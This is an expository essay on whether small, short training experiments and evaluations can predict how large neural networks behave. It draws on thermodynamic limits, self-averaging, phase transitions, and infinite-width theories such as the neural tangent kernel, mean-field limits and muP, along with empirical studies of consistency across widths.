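# Can small, short tests predict how a large neural network behaves over long times?

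## What is the question, and what does physics bring to it?

Machine learning developers routinely train small versions of a planned neural network, watch them for a while, and infer how a much bigger version will behave over a much longer time. Physicists make similar inferences. For example, someone who has measured the density of water in a cup knows, near enough, the density of water in a tank. This inference rests on a mathematical idea called the thermodynamic limit. How far that idea applies to neural networks is unsettled, and the answer depends on which quantity is measured.

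### Networks, training, and three gaps

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights are the network's parameters. Width is the number of neurons (or channels, in image networks) in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

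The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step is θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this recipe is secret. Anyone who has the network can record every weight and every loss value. The obstacle is complexity. Modern systems have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many to follow one at a time, like the molecules of air in a room.

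A test of a small network differs from the real use of a large one in size, duration and number of uses. Duration can mean either training time or running time. Training time measures how much training a network has had, in update steps or data. Running time measures how long a trained model acts on one task, in steps, tokens (word fragments) or hours. The parameters change during training but ordinarily stay fixed during a run, while the model's input changes and comes to include its own earlier output. A result about one kind of duration therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

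A test can match deployment exactly in network size and duration and still cover far fewer uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Suppose a model fails on one query in 100,000, independently each time. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 1% chance of finding any failures, while a day with a billion queries would produce about 10,000.

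### The thermodynamic limit

Doubling both the number of molecules N and the volume V of a gas also doubles its mass and total energy, which physicists call extensive quantities. Its temperature, pressure and density, which are intensive quantities, stay the same. In the thermodynamic limit, N and V grow without bound while the density N/V stays fixed. Quantities per part, such as the energy per molecule, then approach fixed values.

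The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, comes from a calculation with infinitely many particles, yet it accurately describes real gases. The difference between a finite system and its infinite limit is called the finite-size correction, and it is negligible for everyday amounts of gas. Simon and colleagues use this example to justify describing finite neural networks by an infinite limit too.

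Such a limit may not exist, depending on how the system's parts interact. For example, matter under its own gravity clumps instead of spreading out evenly, so a larger amount at the same average density does not behave like a scaled-up version of a smaller amount.

The phrase "at fixed density" also requires choosing what to hold fixed as the system grows, which is easy for a gas but awkward for a network. One candidate is the ratio of training examples to parameters. *Neural Networks*, a review from the older statistical-physics literature, concludes that a proper large-system limit generally requires a training set that grows in proportion to the number of connections. Simon and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously today: with a fixed dataset, an infinitely large network can fit every example perfectly, and the theory no longer captures the gradual improvement across model sizes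 that developers observe. A limit in which two quantities grow together at a fixed relation is called a joint limit, and its result can depend on the relation chosen.

"Per part" is also ambiguous. The average activity of the neurons in a layer is an average over the network's parts, like energy per molecule. The loss is an average over examples, so it may not stay the same as the network grows. Some questions don't concern averages. Whether a model will ever give out a dangerous recipe depends on its worst output, which tends to get worse as more outputs are sampled, even if the average stays the same.

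### Why large samples are quiet

The simplest model of a magnet shows why intensive quantities become predictable. Let N units each independently take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each has mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has variance N. The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is N/N² = 1/N. Its standard deviation, or typical distance from zero, is therefore 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 units and 0.001 for 1,000,000. The average has the same expected value at both sizes and is only noisier in the smaller sample.

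Correlation changes this. If every pair of units has correlation ρ, the variance of the average becomes

(1/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which tends to ρ as N grows, and not to zero. A correlation of just 0.01 between all pairs puts a floor of 0.1 under the standard deviation, and no amount of size gets below it. Correlation confined to small groups is much less harmful. If the units come in locked groups of 100, with the groups independent, the system acts like one with N/100 units. The scatter is ten times larger at every size, but it still shrinks.

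| Standard deviation of the average | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Locked groups of 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of 0.01 between all pairs | 0.141 | 0.1005 | 0.1000 |

Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its variation between random copies of a system vanishes as the system grows. For materials with built-in randomness, this means that the variance between samples, divided by the squared mean, goes to zero (Wiseman and Domany, 1995, *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*). The usual argument for self-averaging is that a large sample can be divided into blocks, each much wider than the distance over which parts of the sample influence one another. The blocks are then nearly independent, and the quantity for the whole sample is an average over them, so its scatter falls as the number of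 blocks grows, just as it does for the average of many coin tosses.

The argument fails at a critical point, the temperature at which influence extends across the whole sample, because the sample can no longer be cut into independent blocks. Wiseman and Domany simulated two-dimensional magnets with random bond strengths and found that every quantity they examined was strongly self-averaging far from the critical point. At the critical point, the relative scatter in magnetization did not go to zero as the magnets got larger. When relative scatter does not fall with size, a large sample is no more representative than a small one, and the experimenter needs just as many copies of it.

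For a neural network, the random copies are networks trained from different random starting weights. Developers usually train their largest model once, so they rely on self-averaging whether or not they have checked for it. The block argument does not transfer directly. In a standard layer, every neuron can receive signals from all the neurons before it, and training updates all of them using the same loss, so there is no obvious way to divide the network into separate blocks. Averages may still settle because each neuron's influence becomes small as the layer widens, which is the starting point of infinite-width theory.

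Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in AI safety in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They want to adapt renormalisation, a family of methods that average over fine detail step by step and track which details still matter at the coarser scale. In a magnet, "fine" and "nearby" refer to distance, but in a network, nearness might mean adjacent words in a text or similar internal representations, and the right choice still needs research. They explicitly do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics.

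### Scale invariance is a different claim

Many quantities in machine learning keep changing with size in a regular way instead of settling at a useful value. The standard form is a power law, f(N) = C × N^(−α), where N is the size and C and α are constants. Multiplying N by any factor k multiplies f by k^(−α), whatever the starting value of N. This property is called scale invariance, because the relationship keeps its form when size (or time) is multiplied by a constant.

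Doubling the system size N shows whether a quantity f(N) approaches a nonzero limit or follows a power law. If it approaches a nonzero limit, the ratio f(2N)/f(N) approaches 1, and beyond some size no further extrapolation is needed. If it follows a power law, N^(−α), the ratio is 2^(−α) at every size. A falling power law does have a limit of zero, but knowing that is little help in predicting the value at a particular size.

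Wiseman and Domany's magnets show that a property's average can change predictably with size even when the property is not self-averaging. At the critical point of their simplest model, average magnetization fell with the side length of the lattice as a power law with exponent 0.125, so each doubling of the side lowered it by about 8%. Magnetization at that same point was not self-averaging, and individual samples went on differing from one another.

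The two claims also require different experiments. For a limit, the experimenter needs to show that the system is already large enough. For a power law, the experimenter has to measure several sizes, fit the exponent, and assume that it holds outside the measured range. The best-known example in networks is test loss (the loss on examples kept out of training), which falls as a power law in network size, data and computation. Simon and colleagues say that no existing framework can robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, so for now people measure the rule and trust it. A curve can also combine the two forms, settling toward a floor while its distance from the floor shrinks as a power law. Over a narrow range of sizes, such a curve can be hard to distinguish from a pure power law.

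### Two ways for both arguments to fail

A phase transition is a sudden change in the collective state of a system, as when water freezes. Physicists separate first-order transitions, in which some measured quantity jumps, from continuous ones, in which the jump has shrunk to zero. Small systems do not have phase transitions, which makes it hard to extrapolate from them to large ones. Kadanoff (2009) explains why in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. Physicists calculate a magnet's properties from a sum with one smooth term for each possible arrangement of its spins, the +1 or −1 units. A finite number of smooth terms has a smooth total, so a true jump needs infinitely many terms. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, calls this the "extended singularity theorem". The idea was contentious for a while. At a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals, the physicist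 Hendrik Kramers called a vote on whether the standard sum could explain a sharp transition.

In practice, a large finite system comes so close to jumping that the difference hardly matters, but a small one may show no sign of a jump. For example, if spins are coupled so strongly that all N always point the same way, their average in a magnetic field of strength h, measured relative to temperature, is tanh(Nh), an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. At h = 0.01, a single spin averages 0.01, a block of 100 averages 0.76, and a block of 10,000 averages 1 to any measurable precision. Reversing the field flips the largest block completely but barely changes the single spin's average. Tests on single spins alone would show a gentle, almost straight line, which is accurate for single spins but doesn't reveal the near-jump in large blocks.

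Knowing the individual units well is not enough to predict whether a transition will occur. Kadanoff recounts that Ernst Ising, studying the model of a magnet now named after him, found no transition when the spins sit along a line, however long. Rudolf Peierls and Robert Griffiths later proved that the same spins do line up at low temperature on a flat grid, which differs from the line only in how the spins are connected.

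*Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, another physics review, reports that many networks and learning algorithms also change abruptly as a model parameter or the number of training examples varies. Extrapolating across such a transition fails with a power law just as it does with a limit. A pure power law has no characteristic size, so fitting one to data from below a transition gives no indication of where the transition lies.

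A metastable state causes a different failure. It looks settled for a long time and then gives way to another state, though nothing about the system or its surroundings has to change first. Clean water cooled gently below 0 °C can stay liquid for hours and then freeze all at once. A magnet can keep pointing the old way after a weak field has reversed. Before the switch, the system can pass every check described so far, with steady intensive quantities, small fluctuations, and agreement between large and small samples. Wiseman and Domany define self-averaging on the assumption that each measurement lasts long enough for fluctuations in time to average out. A short test may not last that long, and the waiting time before a switch may depend on the system's size.

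Whether training has such states in the physicist's sense depends partly on how the terms of physics are translated to neural networks. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) match loss to energy, parameters to microscopic variables such as spins, and a network with far more parameters than it needs to a system in the thermodynamic limit. Certain narrow low points of the loss correspond to metastable states. They caution that the loss is not strictly an energy function, since it depends on the data and can shift with the training procedure, and that the noise in training need not lead to any thermal equilibrium. The second caution matters here because the textbook results about gases and magnets mostly describe systems already in equilibrium, whereas developers stop training according to a budget or schedule.

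### The argument in premises

The case for trusting small, short tests can be written as seven premises and a conclusion.

1. As a family of networks grows under a stated rule, the quantity of interest settles to a fixed value.
2. The small network in the experiment is already close to that value, and copies trained from different random starts agree with one another.
3. Small and large networks that agree early in training still agree late in training.
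4. A quantity that does not settle follows a fixed rule, such as a power law, and the rule measured at small sizes holds at large ones.
5. No abrupt change in behaviour lies between the tested conditions and the real ones, including changes that a smooth average would fail to show.
6. A modest number of uses without failure is good evidence about a very large number of uses.
7. What a model does in a short run shows what it will do in a long one.

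Conclusion: small, short tests predict how a large network behaves over long times.

Few predictions need all seven. A developer predicting the final loss of a large training run can ignore running time and the number of uses, and can rely on either a settled value or a power law. Predicting that a large model will stay harmless through days of unsupervised work, for millions of users, requires nearly all of them.

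The first two premises are close to what Simon and colleagues call the "Discretization Hypothesis", which holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. They say that much theoretical work depends on this hypothesis, though nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They would count a general benefit from finite size that could not be had any other way as evidence against it. A limit could also exist and still be the wrong one to study. In the simplest infinite-width limit, according to *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), the interactions between neurons disappear and the network learns no internal representations of its data. Even if true, the hypothesis covers only width, depth and perhaps training settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, not how long a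 finished model runs or how many people use it.

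## Do neural networks have a size-independent limit?

Mathematicians have proved that a neural network's training behaviour approaches a limit as its layers widen. There are several possible limits, and which one a network approaches depends on its parameterization, the rule for how initial weights, output scale and learning rates change with network size. A short calculation for a network with one hidden layer shows why.

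### How far does one weight move?

Let the network have n hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = n^(−s) × Σ a_i φ(w_i·x),

where Σ adds over the neurons. Neuron i has incoming weights w_i, applies the fixed nonlinear function φ, and feeds the output through the weight a_i. All weights start as independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1. The exponent s sets the output scale: s = 1/2 means dividing the sum by √n, and s = 1 means dividing it by n.

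Before training, the terms have random signs, so their sum typically has a size of about √n. The output therefore starts at a size of about n^(1/2−s).

Now take one training step on an input x. Gradient descent changes a_i by

Δa_i = −η g n^(−s) φ(w_i·x),

where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. So one weight moves by about η n^(−s), and the incoming weights move by a similar amount. The changes in the a_i alter the output at x by

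n^(−s) × Σ Δa_i φ(w_i·x) = −η g n^(−2s) × Σ φ(w_i·x)².

Every term in the last sum is a square, so the terms don't cancel and the sum grows in proportion to n instead of √n. The output changes by about η n^(1−2s).

For training to work at every width, that change must neither vanish nor explode as n grows, so the learning rate η must scale as n^(2s−1). Each weight then moves by an amount proportional to η n^(−s) per step, which scales as n^(s−1).

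| | Sum divided by √n | Sum divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to n |
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√n |
| Change in output per step | about 1 | about 1 |
| Movement of one weight per step | about 1/√n | about 1 |
| Same movement at n = 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 1 |

Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, found these exponents by similar heuristic power counting and checked them numerically. The formula also covers intermediate values of s. At s = 3/4, the movement is n^(−1/4), so it still shrinks toward zero as the network widens, but slowly. The network must be 10,000 times as wide for the movement to fall tenfold. Above s = 1, the movement grows with width and training becomes unstable. Dividing by n (s = 1) is therefore the only choice in this family that keeps individual weights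 moving as the network widens without making training unstable.

### Dividing by √n: the lazy limit

When the sum is divided by √n, each weight barely moves, yet the output changes substantially because n tiny movements all push in the same direction. To predict the result, it helps to ask how much a step on input x changes the output at some other input x′. The answer is proportional to

K(x, x′) = (1/n) × Σ [φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x′) + a_i² φ′(w_i·x) φ′(w_i·x′) x·x′],

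where φ′ is the slope of φ. The first product comes from changing the output weights and the second from changing the incoming ones.

K is an average over neurons, so at the start of training it differs between random copies of the network by only roughly 1/√n. Training moves each weight by only about 1/√n, which changes K by at most the same order. As n goes to infinity, K becomes the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved this for fully connected networks of any depth in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. K is now known by the name in that title, where "kernel" means a function that measures how strongly two inputs are coupled.

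A constant kernel makes training linear. The output also contains terms in which a change in a_i multiplies a change in w_i, but according to Golikov these shrink as 1/n. For squared error, the gap between the network's output and the target then splits into independent components, each of which decays as e^(−λt) with its own rate λ. The kernel and the data determine these rates before training begins. At time t = 5, for example, a component with λ = 1 has fallen to 0.7% of its starting size, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%.

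This is a very strong size-independent limit because it describes the whole training curve, not only its end point. But the theorem applies only to a training period whose length stays fixed as the width grows.

The drawback of this limit is that the network's features, meaning its hidden neurons' responses to a given input, change during training by an amount that shrinks to zero as the network widens. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) tested the effect of this on Word2Vec, an early language task in which a network learns a list of numbers for each word, so that related words get similar lists. In this limit, the lists for large US cities and for US states remained essentially random. In networks that could learn features, cities and states separated into groups, more clearly as the width increased.

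Researchers call this regime lazy training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) defines it as a model behaving like its linear approximation around the starting weights, and attributes it to the scale of the model's output. Essentially any model with adjustable parameters, not just a wide network, can train lazily if its output starts close to zero and is multiplied by a suitable scale factor.

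### Dividing by n: the mean-field limit

With s = 1, the output is a plain average over neurons. It depends only on what fraction of neurons have each combination of weights, just as the pressure of a gas depends on how many molecules have each velocity and not on which molecules they are. A density ρ(a, w) can therefore replace the list of neurons, and the output becomes

f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw.

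Training moves every neuron by the same rule. A neuron's velocity depends on its own weights and on the current error, and the error depends on the other neurons only through the density ρ. The current density therefore determines how the density changes. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory, because each particle responds to the average effect of all the others.

*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) turned this into an equation for the flow of ρ and proved explicit bounds on how far stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent that estimates the slope from a few examples at a time) deviates from it at finite width. The equation also conserves neurons locally. If the density splits into two separate clusters, the share of neurons in each stays fixed while they remain apart, because neurons move continuously and cannot jump the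 gap.

Individual weights move by a finite amount at any width, so features change too. Simon and colleagues illustrate this by repeating an experiment by Chizat and colleagues. A "student" network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" of three neurons. The student's output is an average over its neurons multiplied by a constant α. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

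The constant α connects the two limits. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) multiplies the average of the neurons' outputs by α and divides each neuron's velocity by α, so the network's output changes as fast as before while the neurons move less. Dividing the sum by √n is the same as taking an average and setting α = √n, which is about 14 for 200 neurons and 1,000 for a million. Networks with this scaling therefore get lazier as they grow. Small ones may learn features that large ones do not, and a developer who studied only small ones would have no reason to expect the difference.

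### Extending the mean-field limit to deep networks

Dividing by n in every layer is an obvious way to build a deep mean-field network, but it does not work with ordinary training. Each layer averages terms with random signs, which shrinks the signal by a factor of about √n, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Golikov found that with three or more hidden layers, gradient descent has no useful limit of this kind, although a different training algorithm, which rescales each weight's step, does.

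Yang and Hu solved the problem by shrinking only the output weights. A calculation for the usual setup shows why this helps. If the last hidden layer has n neurons and n inputs of ordinary size, its weights and the output weights both start at about 1/√n. The training signal reaching a hidden neuron is proportional to its output weight, so one step at learning rate η changes each of its incoming weights by about η/√n. Those changes line up with the inputs, so together they change the neuron's response by about η√n. The n neurons then change the output by n × (1/√n) × η√n = ηn. To keep the output finite as n grows, the developer must shrink η to about 1/n. Each neuron's response then moves by only about 1/√n, which puts the usual setup in the lazy limit.

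If the output weights start at 1/n instead, the same step changes a neuron's response by n × η/n = η and the output by n × (1/n) × η = η. With a constant learning rate η, neither change depends on the width n, so the network learns features at any width.

Yang and Hu call the full rule the maximal update parameterization, or μP. For plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed number of inputs, it amounts to the following.

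| Layer | Typical starting weight | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | ηn |
| Hidden | 1/√n | η |
| Output | 1/n | η/n |

*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes the maximal update parameterization (μP) as "maximal" because every layer learns features, and any larger scale factor in a layer would make the responses or their changes grow without bound as the width increases. With one hidden layer, μP reduces to the mean-field limit.

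A deep network can also learn features while its individual weights barely move. In a hidden layer of width 10,000, a typical weight starts at 0.01 and moves by about 0.0001 in a step, or 1% of its size. The neuron's response still changes appreciably, because the 10,000 aligned changes add up while the 10,000 random starting weights largely cancel. To tell whether a deep network is lazy, an experimenter should therefore measure how much its hidden neurons' responses to fixed inputs change, not how far its weights have moved.

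Yang and Hu checked the learning rates on networks with two hidden layers that classified small images. The largest learning rate that worked fell in proportion to 1/width in the usual setup and stayed constant under μP. They also explain why averages settle even though every neuron in a fully connected network influences every other. In the limit, the responses of neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from a single distribution at every stage of training. Averages over a block of magnet settle for a similar reason, because distant parts of the block are nearly independent.

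Their proof needs only mild conditions on the nonlinear function and the loss, but like the lazy-limit theorem, it applies to a training time that does not grow with the width.

### Thirteen limits, or two kinds?

The number of limits depends on what qualifies as one. Golikov (2020), in *Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, considered one-hidden-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. The exponent p describes how the starting output weights change with width, and q describes how the learning rate does, measured relative to the squared size of the starting weights. Golikov required one training step to change the output by an amount comparable to the output itself. The exponents that satisfy this form a band where p + q is between −1/2 and 0.

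Four conditions then cut the band into pieces:

- The starting output stays finite (p = −1/2).
- The starting kernel stays finite (2p + q = −1).
- The starting kernel and output have the same order of size (p + q = −1/2).
- The kernel changes noticeably in the first step (p + q = 0).

Each condition defines a straight line, and the lines divide the band into 13 pieces: three areas, seven line segments and three points. Golikov showed that all the scaling rules within a piece lead to the same limit and that no two pieces share a limit, so there are 13 limits.

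The three points that satisfy the most conditions are the lazy limit, the mean-field limit, and a limit close to what happens when a developer widens a network without changing the learning rate. In this third limit, the output becomes infinite after one training step, but a two-way classifier can still work because only the sign of its output matters.

An ordinary finite network informally meets all four conditions. Its starting output and kernel are moderate in size, and the kernel changes during training. No scaling rule in Golikov's family can keep all of these properties at infinite width, because p + q would have to equal both −1/2 and 0. Golikov proposes avoiding this conflict by adding a correction at initialization, but the result is the limit of a modified network, not of the original one.

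Yang and Hu find fewer limits because they exclude rules under which outputs or internal responses explode. They prove that under every remaining rule that lets the network learn, the limit either learns features or has a constant kernel, never both. They also prove that any feature-learning limit must start with an output of exactly zero. Their result covers any depth and uses standard training, whereas Golikov's proofs assume that the two layers estimate their slopes from different data samples. Golikov points out that these estimates are still correct on average, but Yang and Hu call the assumption "very unnatural".

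Neural networks can have a large-size limit, but it is defined only once the developer has specified the parameterization, the rule for how settings such as the learning rate change with network size. Similarly, a gas has a large-size limit only if its density is held fixed. If a series of small experiments doesn't follow the same rule at every size, its results may not approach any limit.

### Depth has two limits of its own

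Very deep networks are usually residual networks, in which each layer computes a correction and adds it to a running signal. A network with L layers adds L corrections, so each one has to shrink as L grows or the signal will explode.

If each correction carries a factor of 1/L, the random corrections at the start of training add up to a size of about √L × 1/L = 1/√L, which vanishes as L grows. Only systematic corrections then affect the signal, and it changes smoothly from layer to layer. With a factor of 1/√L, the random corrections add up to a size of about √L × 1/√L = 1. The signal then follows a random walk through the layers, and training adds a steady drift.

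Simon and colleagues report that networks in these two limits reach qualitatively different solutions, even for realistic architectures such as transformers, the design behind most language models. They say it is still unclear which limit matters more. So the choice of parameterization comes up again with depth, and this time theorists have not agreed on which one to use.

Developers usually increase width and depth together, but the limit can depend on how each one grows. The two limits commute if the result is the same whether width grows first, depth grows first, or both grow together at any relative rate. Suppose each layer of a plain, non-residual network multiplies the squared size of a signal by 1 + 1/n on average, where n is the width, so that after L layers the factor is (1 + 1/n)^L. This factor tends to 1 if n goes to infinity first, to infinity if L does, and to about 2.718 if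 the two stay equal as they grow. A network 1,000 neurons wide gives a factor of 1.01 at 10 layers and about 22,000 at 10,000 layers, so no single limit describes both networks.

*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) proves that the order in which width and depth go to infinity does not matter when linear residual networks are trained. Earlier work had established this for residual networks with the 1/√L factor before training, when the layers are independent. Training is harder to analyse because each layer's update depends on all the other layers. Chaintron and colleagues had already analysed training under the 1/L factor, where the signal moves smoothly and the mathematics is different.

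Zhang and Hayou's network has no nonlinear functions. Its signal starts as Y_0 = W_0 x and follows

Y_ℓ = Y_(ℓ−1) + (1/√L) W_ℓ Y_(ℓ−1),

for layers ℓ = 1 to L. The output is an average over the final signal, as in μP. They hold the first and last sets of weights fixed, train the L matrices in between, and use squared error on a single example, with an extension to finite training sets in an appendix. The network is linear in its input, but its output involves a product of L trained matrices, so training is not linear in the weights.

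After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the output converges in probability to η y q e, where η is the learning rate, y is the target, q is the average squared size of the input's entries, and e is about 2.718. This means that as width and depth both grow, the chance that the output differs from this value by more than any given amount goes to zero. The factor e appears because each of the L layers multiplies the squared signal by about 1 + 1/L, and (1 + 1/L)^L approaches e as L grows. Yet at every fixed width, the average squared output goes to infinity as depth grows. Both can be true because rare random starts produce enormous first updates that dominate this average, while most starts give an output near the limit.

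The exceptions disappear if training caps the total size of each update, a common precaution called gradient clipping. Under clipping, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the network's output and the limit is at most

C_T × (1/√n + 1/√L)

at every step up to step T. Making the network four times as wide and four times as deep halves this bound, whereas widening alone leaves the depth term in place. The authors prove that the width rate cannot be improved, and their experiments suggest that the depth rate can.

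The constant C_T does not depend on width or depth, but it may depend on T, the number of training steps, which stays fixed as the network grows. The theorem therefore applies to ever larger networks trained for, say, 1,000 steps each. It does not cover the usual practice of training larger networks for more steps.

### Trained neurons are not identical. Does that matter?

A theory that treats neurons as interchangeable, like the molecules of a gas, looks wrong from the outset, because the neurons of a trained network specialise. One might respond to edges in a picture and another to faces.

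Mean-field theory requires identical particles to follow the same rule, but they can be in different states. Gas molecules, for example, have different speeds, and the theory of gases describes how many have each speed. Neurons in a layer start as draws from the same distribution and follow the same update rule, and exchanging two of them along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Huang and Deng argue that in networks that learn features, specialisation resembles symmetry breaking in physics, but the exact symmetry under reordering neurons remains. In the student-teacher experiment, the neurons specialised in three directions, and the density still described them well, as three clusters.

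Huang and Deng also report proofs of how close the neurons come to being independent. For networks trained with added random noise, and under fairly strong mathematical assumptions, the difference per neuron between the actual joint distribution and that of fully independent neurons eventually falls to about 1/n. They caution that this artificial noise differs from the noise of ordinary training. For deeper networks, theorists follow one representative neuron influenced by random noise and a memory of earlier training. They require these influences to be consistent with what a whole population of such neurons would produce.

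The reply works well for common types of neuron and poorly for rare ones. Suppose each neuron's random start gives it a 10% chance of taking on a given specialised role, independently of the others. In a network of 100 neurons, about 10% will have that role, give or take 3 percentage points. In a network of 10,000, the margin falls to 0.3 points. But if the chance is 1 in 10,000, a network of 100 neurons has only a 1% chance of containing any such neuron, while a network of 100,000 will usually have around ten. Those ten would barely affect the network's average, but if they mattered to some unusual behaviour, tests on the small network would not reveal it. Mean-field theorems about the output do not rule this out, because they control averages over the whole population.

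The interchangeability also holds only within a layer. Neurons in different layers have different functions by design, so depth needs a separate limit.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

The theorems so far concern simplified networks. To apply them to working systems, theorists rely on the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks approximate infinite ones. According to Simon and colleagues, an infinitely wide network would be described by the density of neuron activity in each layer, and an infinitely deep one by a signal that changes continuously, either smoothly or with random jitter. Small learning rates turn training steps into a continuous flow. On this view, making a network bigger mainly reduces an approximation error and requires more computation.

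If this hypothesis is right, finite-size corrections should typically make performance worse while saving data, time, memory and computing power. A general benefit of finite size would refute the hypothesis only if there were no other way to get that benefit.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis that neural networks have a size-independent limit. Yang and Hu computed the infinite-width μP limit exactly for Word2Vec and for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. In both, the infinite network did better than finite ones, and the finite ones approached it as they widened. Golikov cites work by Arora and colleagues in which ordinary finite image networks outperformed their own lazy limit. This result counts against the lazy limit but not against the hypothesis, because the feature-learning limit offers a way to get what the lazy limit lacks without being finite.

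Learning rates are a similar case. Large steps steer training towards regions where the loss surface is less sharply curved, which sometimes improves performance on new data. Infinitely small steps would lose this effect. According to Simon and colleagues, recent work reproduces the whole path of training for several algorithms, when each step uses the full dataset, with a continuous flow plus a penalty on curvature. A continuous system can therefore have the same benefit.

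These examples show how much the hypothesis depends on the words "in any other way". A defender can answer almost any advantage of finite networks by proposing a different limit or an extra term, and the hypothesis doesn't specify in advance which limit is right. Transformers have even more possible limits, because they can also grow in the number and size of their attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another), the length of text they handle, and the number of specialised sub-networks.

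The proposed test also measures performance, but extrapolation requires predictability. A small network that performs worse than its limit in a perfectly regular way would be an excellent guide to larger networks. A small network could also match the limit's average loss and still make different mistakes. To predict a particular behaviour from small models, a developer needs the corrections for that behaviour to be small or regular, whether or not they improve performance.

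Simon and colleagues answer objections to theory in general, some of which bear directly on limits. One is that a theory of neurons and weights is too fine-grained to explain a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. They reply that deep learning needs study at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology, and they place their own programme at the physics end, the farthest from a model's personality and goals. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but in making it they effectively concede the objection for anyone who hopes to extrapolate those traits. Limits have been proven for outputs, kernels and densities of neurons, but nobody has derived one for a trait such as honesty.

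Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. They reply that it needs both, and the lazy limit supports this. In that limit, the kernel is known in advance for any given architecture, but how fast errors decay also depends on the data, so a developer who changes the data along with the width also changes the limit.

The last objection is that the systems that theorists can solve are primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues accept this and expect closing the gap to take considerable time, but they argue that partial theories are already useful. Their best example is μP, which lets developers tune learning rates on small models and reuse them on large ones. They add that the mathematics does not fully explain why this works so well. The theorems describe networks as width goes to infinity, but real models have widths far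 smaller than the number of training examples, so the usefulness of μP depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as networks widen.

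## How close are networks of practical size to that limit?

The theorems about infinite width do not establish how wide a network must be before it behaves much like the limit. To find out, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained the same designs at many widths and compared the results. They used μP, the scaling rule that keeps features changing at any width. In their main experiments, they avoided repeating data so that the networks had little chance to memorise examples.

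### What settled, and at what width

The image networks were ResNet-18s, a standard residual design. Vyas and colleagues trained them to label either small pictures from CIFAR-5m, a set of five million, or about a million photographs from ImageNet, a harder set. The language networks were four-layer transformers that guessed hidden words in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Task | Training | Width at which loss curves nearly matched |
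|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes, with images heavily altered each time | Near 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | One pass | About 4,000 |

Developers use networks this wide. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288. But harder tasks needed more width, and GPT-3 learned from far more text than Wikitext-103 contains, so the table doesn't show that GPT-3 was close to its own limit. When Vyas and colleagues trained transformers on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, the loss curves matched early in training and separated later, and the curves of the wider networks stayed together for longer.

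Two networks with the same loss can make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues also tracked predictions on single inputs. They recorded the logit (the raw score a network gives to a possible answer) of the correct answer for particular test images and hidden words. As width grew, these logits approached those of the widest network. This is weak evidence on its own, since the widest network matches itself by definition. The difference between each width and the next also shrank, which is stronger evidence.

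The networks also became alike internally. Before training, the responses of the neurons in a layer followed a bell curve. After training on CIFAR-5m they no longer did, but their distribution had nearly the same shape at every large width. The networks' attention matrices, which record how much a transformer draws on each word when it processes another, converged too. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even the fluctuations in the loss caused by individual batches of data matched across widths.

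The agreement depends on the parameterization. Under the lazy scaling, networks of the same widths did not match on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set. The wider ones trained more slowly because their features changed less.

### Matching predictions and conduct in use

All of these comparisons concern one prediction at a time, on text or images that people supplied. A deployed language model writes many words in a row, and each depends on the words it has already written. Suppose a narrow and a wide model would choose the same next word 99% of the time. The chance that they write the same 500-word answer is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and after the first difference they are continuing different texts. The two answers may still be equally good, but agreement on single words can't show whether the models behave differently in a way that matters.

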